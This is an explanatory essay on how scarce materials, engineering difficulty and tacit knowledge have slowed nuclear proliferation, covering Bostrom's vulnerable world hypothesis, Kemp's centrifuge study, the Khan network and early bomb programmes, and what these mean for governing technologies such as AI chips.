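# Resource and engineering constraints on advanced technologies, and their use in governance

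## What makes a technology hard to build, and why does that matter for governance?

Resource and engineering constraints are the limits that money, materials, energy, equipment and technical difficulty place on who can build a technology. Nuclear weapons are the best-known case. Physicists have understood the principle behind them since the 1930s, yet only nine states possess them and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group ever has. This is partly because of treaties and partly because nobody can build a bomb without kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either material is hard and costs a great deal. Governments have tried to use such constraints by restricting exports of nuclear equipment and, more recently, of the chips that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Whether these policies work depends on what is scarce, who lacks it, and how long the scarcity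 lasts.

### Invention, development, copying and use

A technology passes through four stages, and a shortage that holds up one of them may leave the others untouched.

Invention is the step at which someone first sees that a thing can be done and roughly how. Often only the idea is missing. People had been weaving for about 5,000 years before the flying shuttle, a simple device that carries thread across a loom, appeared in 1733. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a survey of technologies that people delayed or dropped, AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas attributes the shuttle's late arrival to inventors overlooking an easy gain.

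Development turns an idea into something that works. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction during a walk in September 1933. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that turned his idea into a bomb, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, according to *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023).

Copying a technology means developing it while already knowing that it can be done. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. Spies helped, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), accepts the historical judgement that the Soviet effort would have succeeded within another year or two without them. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory paid three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and its experts apparently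 found the design credible. The physicists only had to produce a design on paper, and the obstacle for a country taking the same route would have been getting the fissile material. Jeffrey Heninger argues in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that copying is generally much easier than inventing, because the designs and skills already exist and the benefits are clear. He concludes that regulators can prevent an innovation more easily than they can prevent its spread.

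A technology can be expensive or dangerous to use even after it has been built. For a short time in the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air continuously so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. It already had the bombs and the aircraft, but the running cost and the added risk of an accidental or unauthorised attack counted against the practice.

### Kinds of constraint

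A technology faces a resource constraint when it needs money, energy, equipment or materials, such as plutonium, that few actors can get. It faces an engineering constraint when it is hard to make work reliably, even if everyone knows the principle. American designers had the money and material for the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, but they still misjudged their device. They expected it to release the energy of 6 million tons of conventional explosive, and it released the energy of 15 million tons.

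The binding constraint is the input whose shortage currently limits progress, so more of any other input would help little. It may not be the one an outsider would guess. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 as wholesale electricity, so energy was never what made nuclear weapons expensive. For a state with good physicists but no plutonium, the binding constraint is the material, and hiring more physicists would barely help. Once the state has the material, something else becomes binding, perhaps a missile to carry the weapon.

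Some inputs are harder to count, such as tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice or from experienced colleagues and that documents do not fully convey. A choke point is a stage of production controlled by so few suppliers that they, or their governments, can deny others access to it. Policies that exploit choke points are supply-side controls, which try to stop a technology by denying its inputs. Other policies try to reduce demand for the technology. For example, a promise to defend an ally gives it less reason to want its own nuclear weapons.

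Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes from AI chips, which are processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training creates an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, using large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training is mainly part of development and inference is mainly part of use, and a shortage of chips can limit either. 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP if they ran at full speed for 100 days. Real chips run below full speed, so their total would be lower.

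### Constraints in nature and constraints in law

Some constraints on a technology come from physics and industry, and others come from governments. A law binds people who obey it or whom the state can catch, and a later government can repeal it. Scarcity also binds criminals and hostile states, and no government can repeal it. A better method can overcome scarcity, however, which is why Bostrom advises against research that would let a smaller plant enrich uranium with less energy.

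Technical and legal constraints usually work together. Few people can get plutonium, because no one knows an easy way to make it and because the nuclear non-proliferation treaty controls its distribution. That control would be far harder if plutonium were easy to make. A government can also create a choke point where industry has not. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, so that laboratories would not buy their own synthesis machines. Mistaken beliefs about the law can also hold a technology back. Maas's survey includes the mechanised sawmill, which English investors neglected for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned it.

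### What a constraint can achieve

A constraint can delay a technology, raise its cost, reduce the number of actors who can have it, or prevent it altogether. It often has some of these effects without the others. A licensing rule may double a rich state's costs without delaying it, and a shortage may make no difference to the first builder but still shut out all poorer ones. Delay is easy to undervalue. Bostrom argues that even if every dangerous technology will eventually arrive, postponing one can give defences time to arrive first, and that in some scenarios a single month could matter. Prevention is the hardest effect to confirm, because a technology that doesn't exist yet may only have been delayed.

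The cost of a technology is closely linked to the number of actors able to build it. As an invented example, suppose that the number of organisations able to spend at least B dollars on a project is $100 billion divided by B, and that each of them has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing the result.

| Cost of the project (B) | Organisations able to pay (k/B) | Chance that at least one misuses it |
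|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10 | 1% |
| $1 billion | 100 | 10% |
| $100 million | 1,000 | 63% |

Under the k/B rule, a tenfold fall in cost multiplies the number of capable actors by ten, and a control that doubled the cost would halve it. The last column illustrates Bostrom's general point that where many actors can each act alone, the probability that at least one will do so approaches certainty as their number grows. The k/B rule is only a convenient assumption. If the number of organisations were inversely proportional to the square of the cost, the same tenfold fall would multiply it by a hundred. An organisation that can pay may still lack the material or the skill.

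### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

Bostrom explores how much of the world's nuclear restraint comes from scarcity, and how much from law and deterrence, by imagining an alternative history in which a nuclear explosion requires no rare material, only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in a certain arrangement. No such arrangement exists. In the story, Szilard discovers it in 1933 and tries to keep it secret, but he cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Even if he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, some of the physicists who lose their posts work out the reason, and scientists abroad discover it independently. The government can then only try to restrict the materials, but no modern economy can give up metal. People destroy cities out of ideology, for ransom, or to see what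 happens. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, the survivors live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance.

Deterrence fails in the story because it works only on people who care what happens to them. Bostrom assumes that any large population contains a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. They have little chance of obtaining a bomb while only a handful of governments can build one, but some of them will get one once anybody can.

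From this he generalises to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting illegally, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. He defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

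In Bostrom's account, how hard a technology must be to build before it is safe depends on how much destruction it can cause. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If a year's work by the same team could instead produce a pathogen able to kill billions, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

He also estimates the effect of partial measures. Halving the apocalyptic residual, he suggests, would cut the risk from such technologies by something like 5 or 10 per cent. The effect is this small because nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be. Devastation might take one willing person or thousands, and he treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving a number moves it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5 per cent of a range covering six powers and 10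 per cent of a range covering three. The same arithmetic should apply to halving the number of capable actors, since the danger comes from people who are both willing and able. If so, a control that doubles the cost of a weapon of unknown power gives little protection, while one that raises the cost a thousandfold gives a great deal.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in his 2018 post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted that the world is moving toward such vulnerability, because he had seen no data series in which small groups become more destructive over time. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons on an index of lethality and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. A rifle and a nuclear weapon scored about the same per dollar,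 and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. This is fair evidence about existing weapons, but it has little bearing on Bostrom's subject, a weapon that nobody has invented. Hanson's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that Bostrom uses extreme scenarios to argue for stronger government but barely examines the extreme dangers of stronger government.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that technologies grow step by step out of earlier ones, so researchers could map the dangerous branches in advance and avoid them. He adds that the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation if they could, is not a fixed group. Totalitarian rule radicalises people, so heavy surveillance could enlarge the group it targets.

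Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He does not decide between the two, but he gives a reason not to trust intuition about which is right. He imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, whose inhabitants have never seen a fire and think one impossible. Once they understood the chemistry, one of them could set the whole surface alight.

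The thought experiment supports a conditional claim. If such a powerful weapon needed only household materials, controls on materials would not work, and secrecy and punishment would probably not be enough to compensate. The nuclear record therefore cannot show that treaties and deterrence would suffice by themselves, because they have only been applied to a weapon that is hard to make. Judging how much of the credit belongs to scarcity requires historical evidence, which an invented history cannot provide. The thought experiment also does not show how likely it is that a weapon this easy to make is possible.

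### Will everything possible be built?

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), bears on how long any constraint can last. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". On this view, funding decisions change the order in which capabilities arrive, but a neglected one will still be developed eventually, either by an indirect route or because better instruments have made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

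Bostrom notes that the conjecture could be false if some capability is physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or if people never develop a technology that they could have developed. He also points out that having a capability does not mean using it. If the conjecture is right, no one can permanently prevent a capability from being developed while research continues, but it may still be possible to delay it, raise its cost, reduce the number of actors who have it, and limit its use.

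The historical objection is that people give up promising technologies more often than the conjecture suggests. Maas's list includes a planned 10,000-megaton bomb, the radiological weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned, and most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* adds cases with large peaceful benefits. It values geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. It attributes the lack of progress to scientists and environmental groups, whose opposition has inhibited the necessary experiments.

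Such cases are good evidence that choice, like scarcity, can stop a technology, at least for decades. They are weaker evidence against the conjecture, which concerns basic capabilities in the long run rather than particular machines. Its defenders can always reply that an abandoned technology will come later, but then no finite historical record could refute the conjecture, and it offers little guidance to a government planning for the next ten or twenty years.

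Belief that a technology is inevitable may also help bring it about. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish the claim that AI will inevitably transform society from the weaker claim that it is likely to, which they attribute to Bostrom. They warn that belief in inevitability creates competitive pressure, since anyone who expects the technology to arrive regardless has a reason to get there first. Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because technologies that were never built are mostly forgotten. Restraint came more easily where a project would take a long time and yield no profitable product along the way, where a single institution controlled it, or where the public disliked it. He finds these conditions weak or missing in AI, so he is not optimistic about restraint there.

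## How far did scarce materials slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons are the longest test of whether a scarce material can hold back a technology, because governments have tried for eighty years to keep fissile material from other countries. Scarcity explains much of the weapons' slow spread in the first decades after 1945, when only rich or very determined states could obtain the material. It explains much less since about the 1970s, because many more states have been able to make the material themselves and most of them have chosen not to build a bomb.

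### Fissile material as the choke point

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fissile material, whose atoms can split in a self-sustaining chain reaction. The two most important kinds are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope, or variety, that a uranium bomb needs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and it is hard because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical. Plutonium must be made in a reactor and then separated from the highly radioactive spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call the production of fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon.

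Most of the Manhattan Project's cost of over $20 billion went into plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium. One enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak and covered 44 acres under a single roof. By 1945 it was using nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. Few countries could have paid for such a plant, and any country that built one would have struggled to hide it.

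### The controls built on the scarcity

At first the United States refused to share any nuclear technology. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* calls this strategy "develop and deny" and dates it from 1946 to 1954. The policy already covered the gas centrifuge, which separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* describes how Brazil secretly sent chemists to occupied West Germany to learn about centrifuges and tried to buy some from a German firm. The American occupation authorities refused the sale.

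After 1954 the United States sold reactors on condition that buyers used them peacefully and accepted inspection. It was stricter about enrichment and reprocessing, which can produce weapons material directly. Since 1976 it has mostly avoided reprocessing civilian fuel and has urged other countries to do the same.

Safeguards are the inspections that check whether states keep these promises. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out most of them, using a kind of bookkeeping. Outside a reactor, the quantity of each isotope stays the same, so the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must equal the uranium-235 in its product and waste. Inspectors take inventories and look for a shortfall. Their measurements are imperfect and they can check only samples, so they offer statistical confidence but not certainty. Acton compares safeguards to a burglar alarm because they cannot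 physically stop a state from taking the material, but a state that does so risks early exposure. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

Export controls complement the inspections. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group is voluntary and now has 48 member governments. They agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each licenses its own exporters. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, the group added a list of dual-use goods, meaning industrial equipment that also has nuclear uses.

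Safeguards mainly cover the sites a state declares, and export controls make it harder to equip undeclared ones. A state that can make its own equipment and hide its plant avoids both.

### Kemp's study of the gas centrifuge

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly every state can now use this escape route. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and used formerly secret American and British government studies. In a *3 Questions* interview with MIT News, he counted 21 programmes and said his team had interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran.

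Most of the countries needed little help. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could now assemble. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports a different count from the same study, that 13 of the 20 states had built enrichment facilities without outside help. Jenkins adds that several of the others could have managed alone.

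By the 1960s, uranium could also be enriched for weapons on a much smaller scale. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of the Oak Ridge plant with a centrifuge plant that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could by then have built. The centrifuge plant could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, would fit in a school cafeteria and would run on one diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. Because Kemp compares a minimal plant with an industrial one, the comparison is better evidence of how far the cost of entry fell than of any change in the cost per bomb.

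Acton's estimate is much higher: at least a few hundred million dollars to develop the technology to enrich uranium on a meaningful scale, even with stolen designs and parts. The two figures may differ partly because the lower one is for a small plant and the higher one includes development. Almost all governments could afford either sum.

American officials saw early that gas centrifuges could help nuclear weapons spread. National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes a declassified report in which the contractor Union Carbide, which had worked on centrifuges itself, judged that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission had recruited Gernot Zippe, an engineer who had helped the Soviet Union develop a simpler and more reliable centrifuge,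 to reproduce his work in Virginia. Union Carbide then took up the project, and the National Security Archive cites Kemp's account that a team of no more than 15 people succeeded within 15 months.

Kemp concludes that the technical barrier faded during the 1970s and 1980s because ordinary engineering and manufacturing improved while the necessary technology stayed much the same. Existing controls would not have stopped the programmes he studied, and centrifuge plants are very hard to detect. He therefore wants governments to do more to address the reasons that states seek nuclear weapons, such as threats to their security and the prestige they attach to the bomb. He would keep the controls, because they still hinder access to high-performance centrifuges and to other ways of making fissile material.

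The study is strong evidence that a state with ordinary engineering skills can build a basic centrifuge. Its cases do not fully support the claim that nearly all states could do so, because governments that started centrifuge programmes presumably thought they could finish them, and some, such as Italy and Sweden, had advanced industries. A centrifuge is also only one part of a weapons programme.

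### Pakistan, Libya and Iran

*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation, says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea lacked the ability to make centrifuges themselves and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. If so, it made sense for export controls to target those purchases. But a state may buy abroad to save time, so its purchases do not prove that it could not have made the centrifuges itself.

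Pakistan's programme used plans that the engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Khan built a network of foreign suppliers to equip the programme and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, that on balance the network slowed its customers down. Many other accounts treat it as a disaster for non-proliferation.

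The stolen plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Pakistan dropped a simpler centrifuge of its own to pursue the stolen design. Montgomery, citing Kemp's estimates, says Pakistan took six years to complete its eventual design, compared with an average of two years for simpler domestic designs. Iran and Libya acquired the same difficult design without the skills to make it work well. Iran recognised that the design was poor but could not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009.

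The comparison between six years and two probably overstates the harm the plans did. Montgomery notes that states seeking foreign help are often the least able to use it, so Pakistan might have been slower than average with any design. The two-year figure also covers only the development of a centrifuge. Pakistan still had to produce enough uranium and build a weapon, and it eventually did both.

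Buying abroad also made programmes easier for intelligence agencies to detect. By 2000, American and British intelligence knew that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya. In 2003 they tracked a cargo of centrifuge parts from the factory and had the ship carrying it, the BBC China, intercepted. Khan's customers used the same parts, so exposing the network also revealed much about their programmes. This knowledge helped saboteurs attack Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer virus. Export controls helped by making open purchases difficult and pushing buyers towards a few suppliers that intelligence agencies could watch. They can therefore be useful even when they do not stop a programme, though they give much less warning of one that buys nothing abroad.

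At a Wilson Center event, the analyst Jeffrey Lewis argued that the programmes linked to Khan escaped notice for so long because, until the mid-1990s, most Western experts thought centrifuges were too complex for the countries involved and were therefore less watchful.

Lack of equipment was not what held back Libya's nuclear programme. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, relates that the country bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale enrichment plant and Khan's blueprints for a weapon, but made almost no progress. When inspectors came to remove the equipment after Libya gave up its programme in 2003, much of it was still in its packing crates.

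Iran eventually mastered centrifuge technology. According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*, by early 2025 Iran was enriching uranium at declared sites with more advanced centrifuges than centrifuges of its original model, and its gains in knowledge could not be reversed. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites in June 2025, but bombing leaves much of the experience of building centrifuges intact. Iran has worked on enrichment since the 1980s without joining the nine nuclear-armed states. Export controls, sabotage, a bad first design and Iran's own political choices all helped hold it back, but nobody can say with confidence how many years each accounts for.

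North Korea bought a better centrifuge design from Khan's network and soon made the parts itself. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so even a perfect ban on centrifuges would not have prevented it.

### Poor management and weak demand

Hymans shows that nuclear weapons projects became slower and less successful as technology improved, the opposite of what we would expect if technical difficulty decided who got the bomb. He counts seventeen dedicated projects, meaning those with a clear commitment from the country's top leaders. The first seven all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the next ten, only three had succeeded when he wrote in 2013, taking about seventeen years on average. Iran's outcome was still open.

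Hymans gives the NPT and its controls some of the credit for the slowdown, but not most of it, because the slowdown began while they were still weak. Inspectors and Western intelligence services did not know about Iraq's large programme until after the Gulf War in 1991. Money was not the main problem either. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. On average, the states that succeeded were poorer per head when they started their projects than the states that failed.

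Hymans instead blames management. Most early projects were in countries whose institutions protected scientists from political interference, so technical staff could make technical decisions. Many later ones were under personal rulers who gave arbitrary orders and rewarded loyalty over competence. China was poor and in turmoil but tested a bomb after nine years, which seems to contradict this explanation. Hymans replies that the general in charge, Nie Rongzhen, shielded his experts from Mao's politics, and that a less capable manager would probably not have finished before the Cultural Revolution disrupted the work.

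Scientists may also be unwilling to build a bomb. Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, ordered his scientists to produce one, but many of them trained in the West and stayed there. Others came home and used their foreign contacts to restrain the programme.

Seventeen cases are too few to separate the effect of management from everything else that changed over the period, and it is easy to call a project badly managed once it has failed. The argument against export controls is also incomplete, because controls could have made equipment harder to buy even though the IAEA's detection was poor enough to miss Iraq's programme. Hymans says that Iraq came to depend on "unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers", as one would expect of a buyer shut out of the normal market. Controls may have done the most damage to programmes that were already badly run.

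Kemp partly agrees. He told MIT News that running a research programme is still hard, that Libya and possibly Iraq failed for internal reasons, and that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. But he expects bad institutions to stop only a small subset of future programmes, whereas Hymans thinks they will delay or defeat most attempts by developing countries. If Kemp is right, governments can no longer rely on scarcity to prevent proliferation and urgently need to address states' motives for seeking weapons. They have time to do so on Hymans's view, but a military attack could waste it by rallying reluctant scientists behind their rulers.

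They agree that most states do not want the bomb. Many of the countries that developed centrifuges stopped there, apparently satisfied that they could go further if they had to. Kemp attributes their restraint to good economic and security relations with countries that oppose proliferation, and to a widespread belief that responsible states do without nuclear weapons. Hymans adds that the bomb is useless for almost all military purposes. Montgomery likewise thinks weak motivation helped keep Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany from going beyond exploring a weapon. Jenkins counted only nine states known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear activities after joining the NPT, which by 2014 included almost every country.

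### Why the small number of nuclear states proves little

A state gets nuclear weapons only if it can make fissile material, wants the weapons and manages the project well enough to finish. If any one of these conditions were rarely met, few states would have the weapons. The fact that only nine do therefore doesn't show that scarce fissile material is the reason.

The number of nuclear states alone cannot show how much scarcity slowed the spread of weapons. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 190 states. If 20 can make fissile material and half of those want a bomb and succeed, there will be 10 nuclear states. If 100 can make the material but only one in ten of those wants a bomb and succeeds, there will also be 10. If every state then became able to make the material and the proportions stayed the same, there would be 95 nuclear states in the first case and 19 in the second.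 Limiting the spread therefore depends much more on scarcity in the first case than in the second.

States that have the technology but no weapons provide more useful evidence. Acton, writing in about 2016, counted nine states with both enrichment and reprocessing plants, five with enrichment plants only and one with a reprocessing plant only. Even if these 15 states include all nine with nuclear weapons, at least six had the means of making weapons material but no bomb. Material scarcity cannot explain their restraint, though inspections may help to sustain it. This points towards the second world, at least for countries with advanced industries.

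Scarcity may still have deterred some governments from starting a weapons programme because the cost looked too high. Hymans's figures would not show this, since his seventeen projects include only states that made a serious commitment. Scarcity also matters more for terrorists than for states, since a group without territory or industry would struggle to build even a small enrichment plant. Hymans calls the idea that terrorists could make a bomb entirely by themselves a fantasy, and regards theft or purchase of material as the route to guard against. Securing existing stocks is also a supply-side control, and Kemp's findings about centrifuges do not weaken the case for it.

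### Newer technologies and laser enrichment

The centrifuge weakened the material barrier, and another technology could do so again. However, Montgomery expects 3D printing, artificial intelligence and better satellite and drone surveillance to have little net effect on proliferation. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages: gaining access to it, putting it into use, fitting it into a larger programme, and facing the reaction of other states. A weapons programme can fail at any of them.

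3D printing could help a state make centrifuge parts, but it needs skilled operators and special powders, some of them already under export control. Printed centrifuges would also give off as much heat as ordinary ones, and heat probably helped analysts find a secret North Korean enrichment site. Artificial intelligence could speed up the design of parts and help inspectors find where they are being made. Surveillance makes facilities easier to spot, but it also shows governments which ones they need to hide.

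Montgomery's conclusion that the net effect would be small depends partly on other states continuing to respond, as they did when they strengthened export controls after discovering Iraq's programme and again after discovering Khan's network. His argument is therefore not a reason to relax those controls. It is also based on past technologies, and a much easier way of making fissile material could be an exception.

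Laser enrichment, which uses lasers to help separate uranium isotopes, has been hard to develop even with ample money. Acton reports that the American programme ended in 1999 after 27 years and more than $2 billion. General Electric acquired the rights to an Australian process called Silex in 2006, and its joint venture with Hitachi later said that a Silex plant would be smaller and use less energy than a centrifuge plant. Those features would make it commercially attractive but might make a secret plant harder to find. A working plant would also show other countries that the method was worth pursuing.

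The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a commercial Silex plant in 2012. It considered only how the company would protect classified information and left wider questions about proliferation to the rest of the government, which did not examine them. The company wrote its own assessment, which was reportedly seven pages long, including three of author biographies. More than three years after receiving the licence, the company had still not decided whether to build the plant.

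## How much does hands-on skill slow those who copy a technology?

A state that has fissile material and a stolen weapon design still needs people who can turn them into a bomb. A lack of such people has usually slowed copiers without stopping them. The delay tends to be longest for complicated products that need many specialists to work together, and it shrinks when manufacturers build the skill into equipment that anyone can buy. AI systems might also shrink it by giving beginners expert advice. But in the largest trial so far, models from mid-2025 gave laboratory beginners only modest help, if any.

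### Why written instructions fall short

Written instructions fall short because they leave out tacit knowledge. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the social scientists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi gave the example of riding a bicycle. Most people can ride one but few could explain how, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a long list of instructions.

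In Iran's centrifuge programme, a small omission held up engineers who had the materials and plenty of information. Many of their centrifuges became unbalanced and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually found that the cause was traces of sweat and skin left by technicians who had assembled the parts with bare hands. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, estimates that Iran lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work.

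Once someone had found that fault, they could warn the next team in a single sentence. Other skills are harder to write down because they require judging which differences matter. When a supplier closes, a batch of material varies slightly, or a part arrives scratched, someone must decide whether the product will still work. No set of instructions can cover every such case, so whoever writes them has to assume that the reader already has some of the skill.

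Skilled people can therefore spread a technology where papers alone cannot. In the 1930s the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence and his group published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in a CIA journal, reports that other laboratories often could not build one without help from one of Lawrence's students.

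### What weapons designers know

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995; reprinted in MacKenzie's 1996 book *Knowing Machines*) is the most detailed study of tacit knowledge in weapons work. It begins with how badly the first designers misjudged the task. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised the physicist Edward Teller not to join the new Los Alamos laboratory, because once there was enough plutonium the rest would be "easy and obvious". The first plan for the laboratory, in 1942, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff. Los Alamos had taken on the purification of plutonium as well, but it had also met many engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

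By the 1980s American weapons designers had written much of their knowledge into computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, who said that the programs were not enough. They called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured size of the explosion came within 25 per cent of it, and they relied on experience to know which parts of a program to trust. One had tried and failed to write a secret textbook of weapons design. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and the country had only about fifty good ones in the late 1980s. Dennis also says it takes roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, but he draws on the same research, so his figure is not independent.

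The factories also needed designers' judgement. They reported nicked and scratched parts to the laboratories, and designers at Livermore decided which defects mattered in 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system.

Some of these designers had a motive for stressing their own judgement, because they were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, and testing was one of the ways they acquired that judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the laboratories' computer specialists did not claim that programs could replace it. A harder objection to answer is that the interviewees had mostly worked on compact, highly refined weapons, whose performance depends on small details. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the role of judgement is more open to dispute for larger, cruder weapons.

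Livermore's early years are a more direct test, because its staff could read what Los Alamos had written. The laboratory opened in September 1952, and its first two tests failed the following spring. The first left the tower that held the device standing. Livermore's first successful test came in March 1955.

Dennis treats Livermore's failures as evidence that documents cannot replace experience. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos and was testing a different material, so the failures may show the difficulty of innovating as much as that of copying. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge is evidence against a strong version of their view.

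### How long later nuclear programmes took

If a written design were enough to build a nuclear weapon, later countries should have taken less time than the Manhattan Project. MacKenzie and Spinardi give approximate dates for the first five nuclear states.

| Country | Start of programme to first test | Years | Had people who had designed an earlier bomb | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
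| United States | 1942–1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955–1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955–1964 | 9 | No | No evidence of it |

The Soviet team worked from a detailed description supplied by Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, first asked for 70 people and was asked why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. The information did give the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had.

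Britain had documents about the atomic bomb, as well as more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos as part of its wartime mission. Some of them helped compile a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's parts, but none of them had worked on every part, and they did not know how to make some of the parts. Planners in 1944 had imagined an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By 1952 the programme employed over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them on the weapon. The team also had to change the design it had set out to copy.

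In a more recent case, according to American officials, China gave Pakistan a detailed bomb design, reportedly one that China had already tested. Pakistan apparently still needed several years to master it.

These durations reflect more than skill. Every country in the table also had to produce its own fissile material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi say they cannot tell how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start. Britain also had fewer resources than the United States, and other parts of its government were reluctant to release skilled staff. The record is consistent with missing skill having slowed the copiers, but it cannot be used to work out by how many years.

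The hydrogen bomb's history suggests that later builders can sometimes be quicker. Of the four countries known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three took less time than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees seemed more confident that written knowledge was adequate for this part of the work. The later countries also had the advantage of knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which the Americans had doubted for years.

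### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

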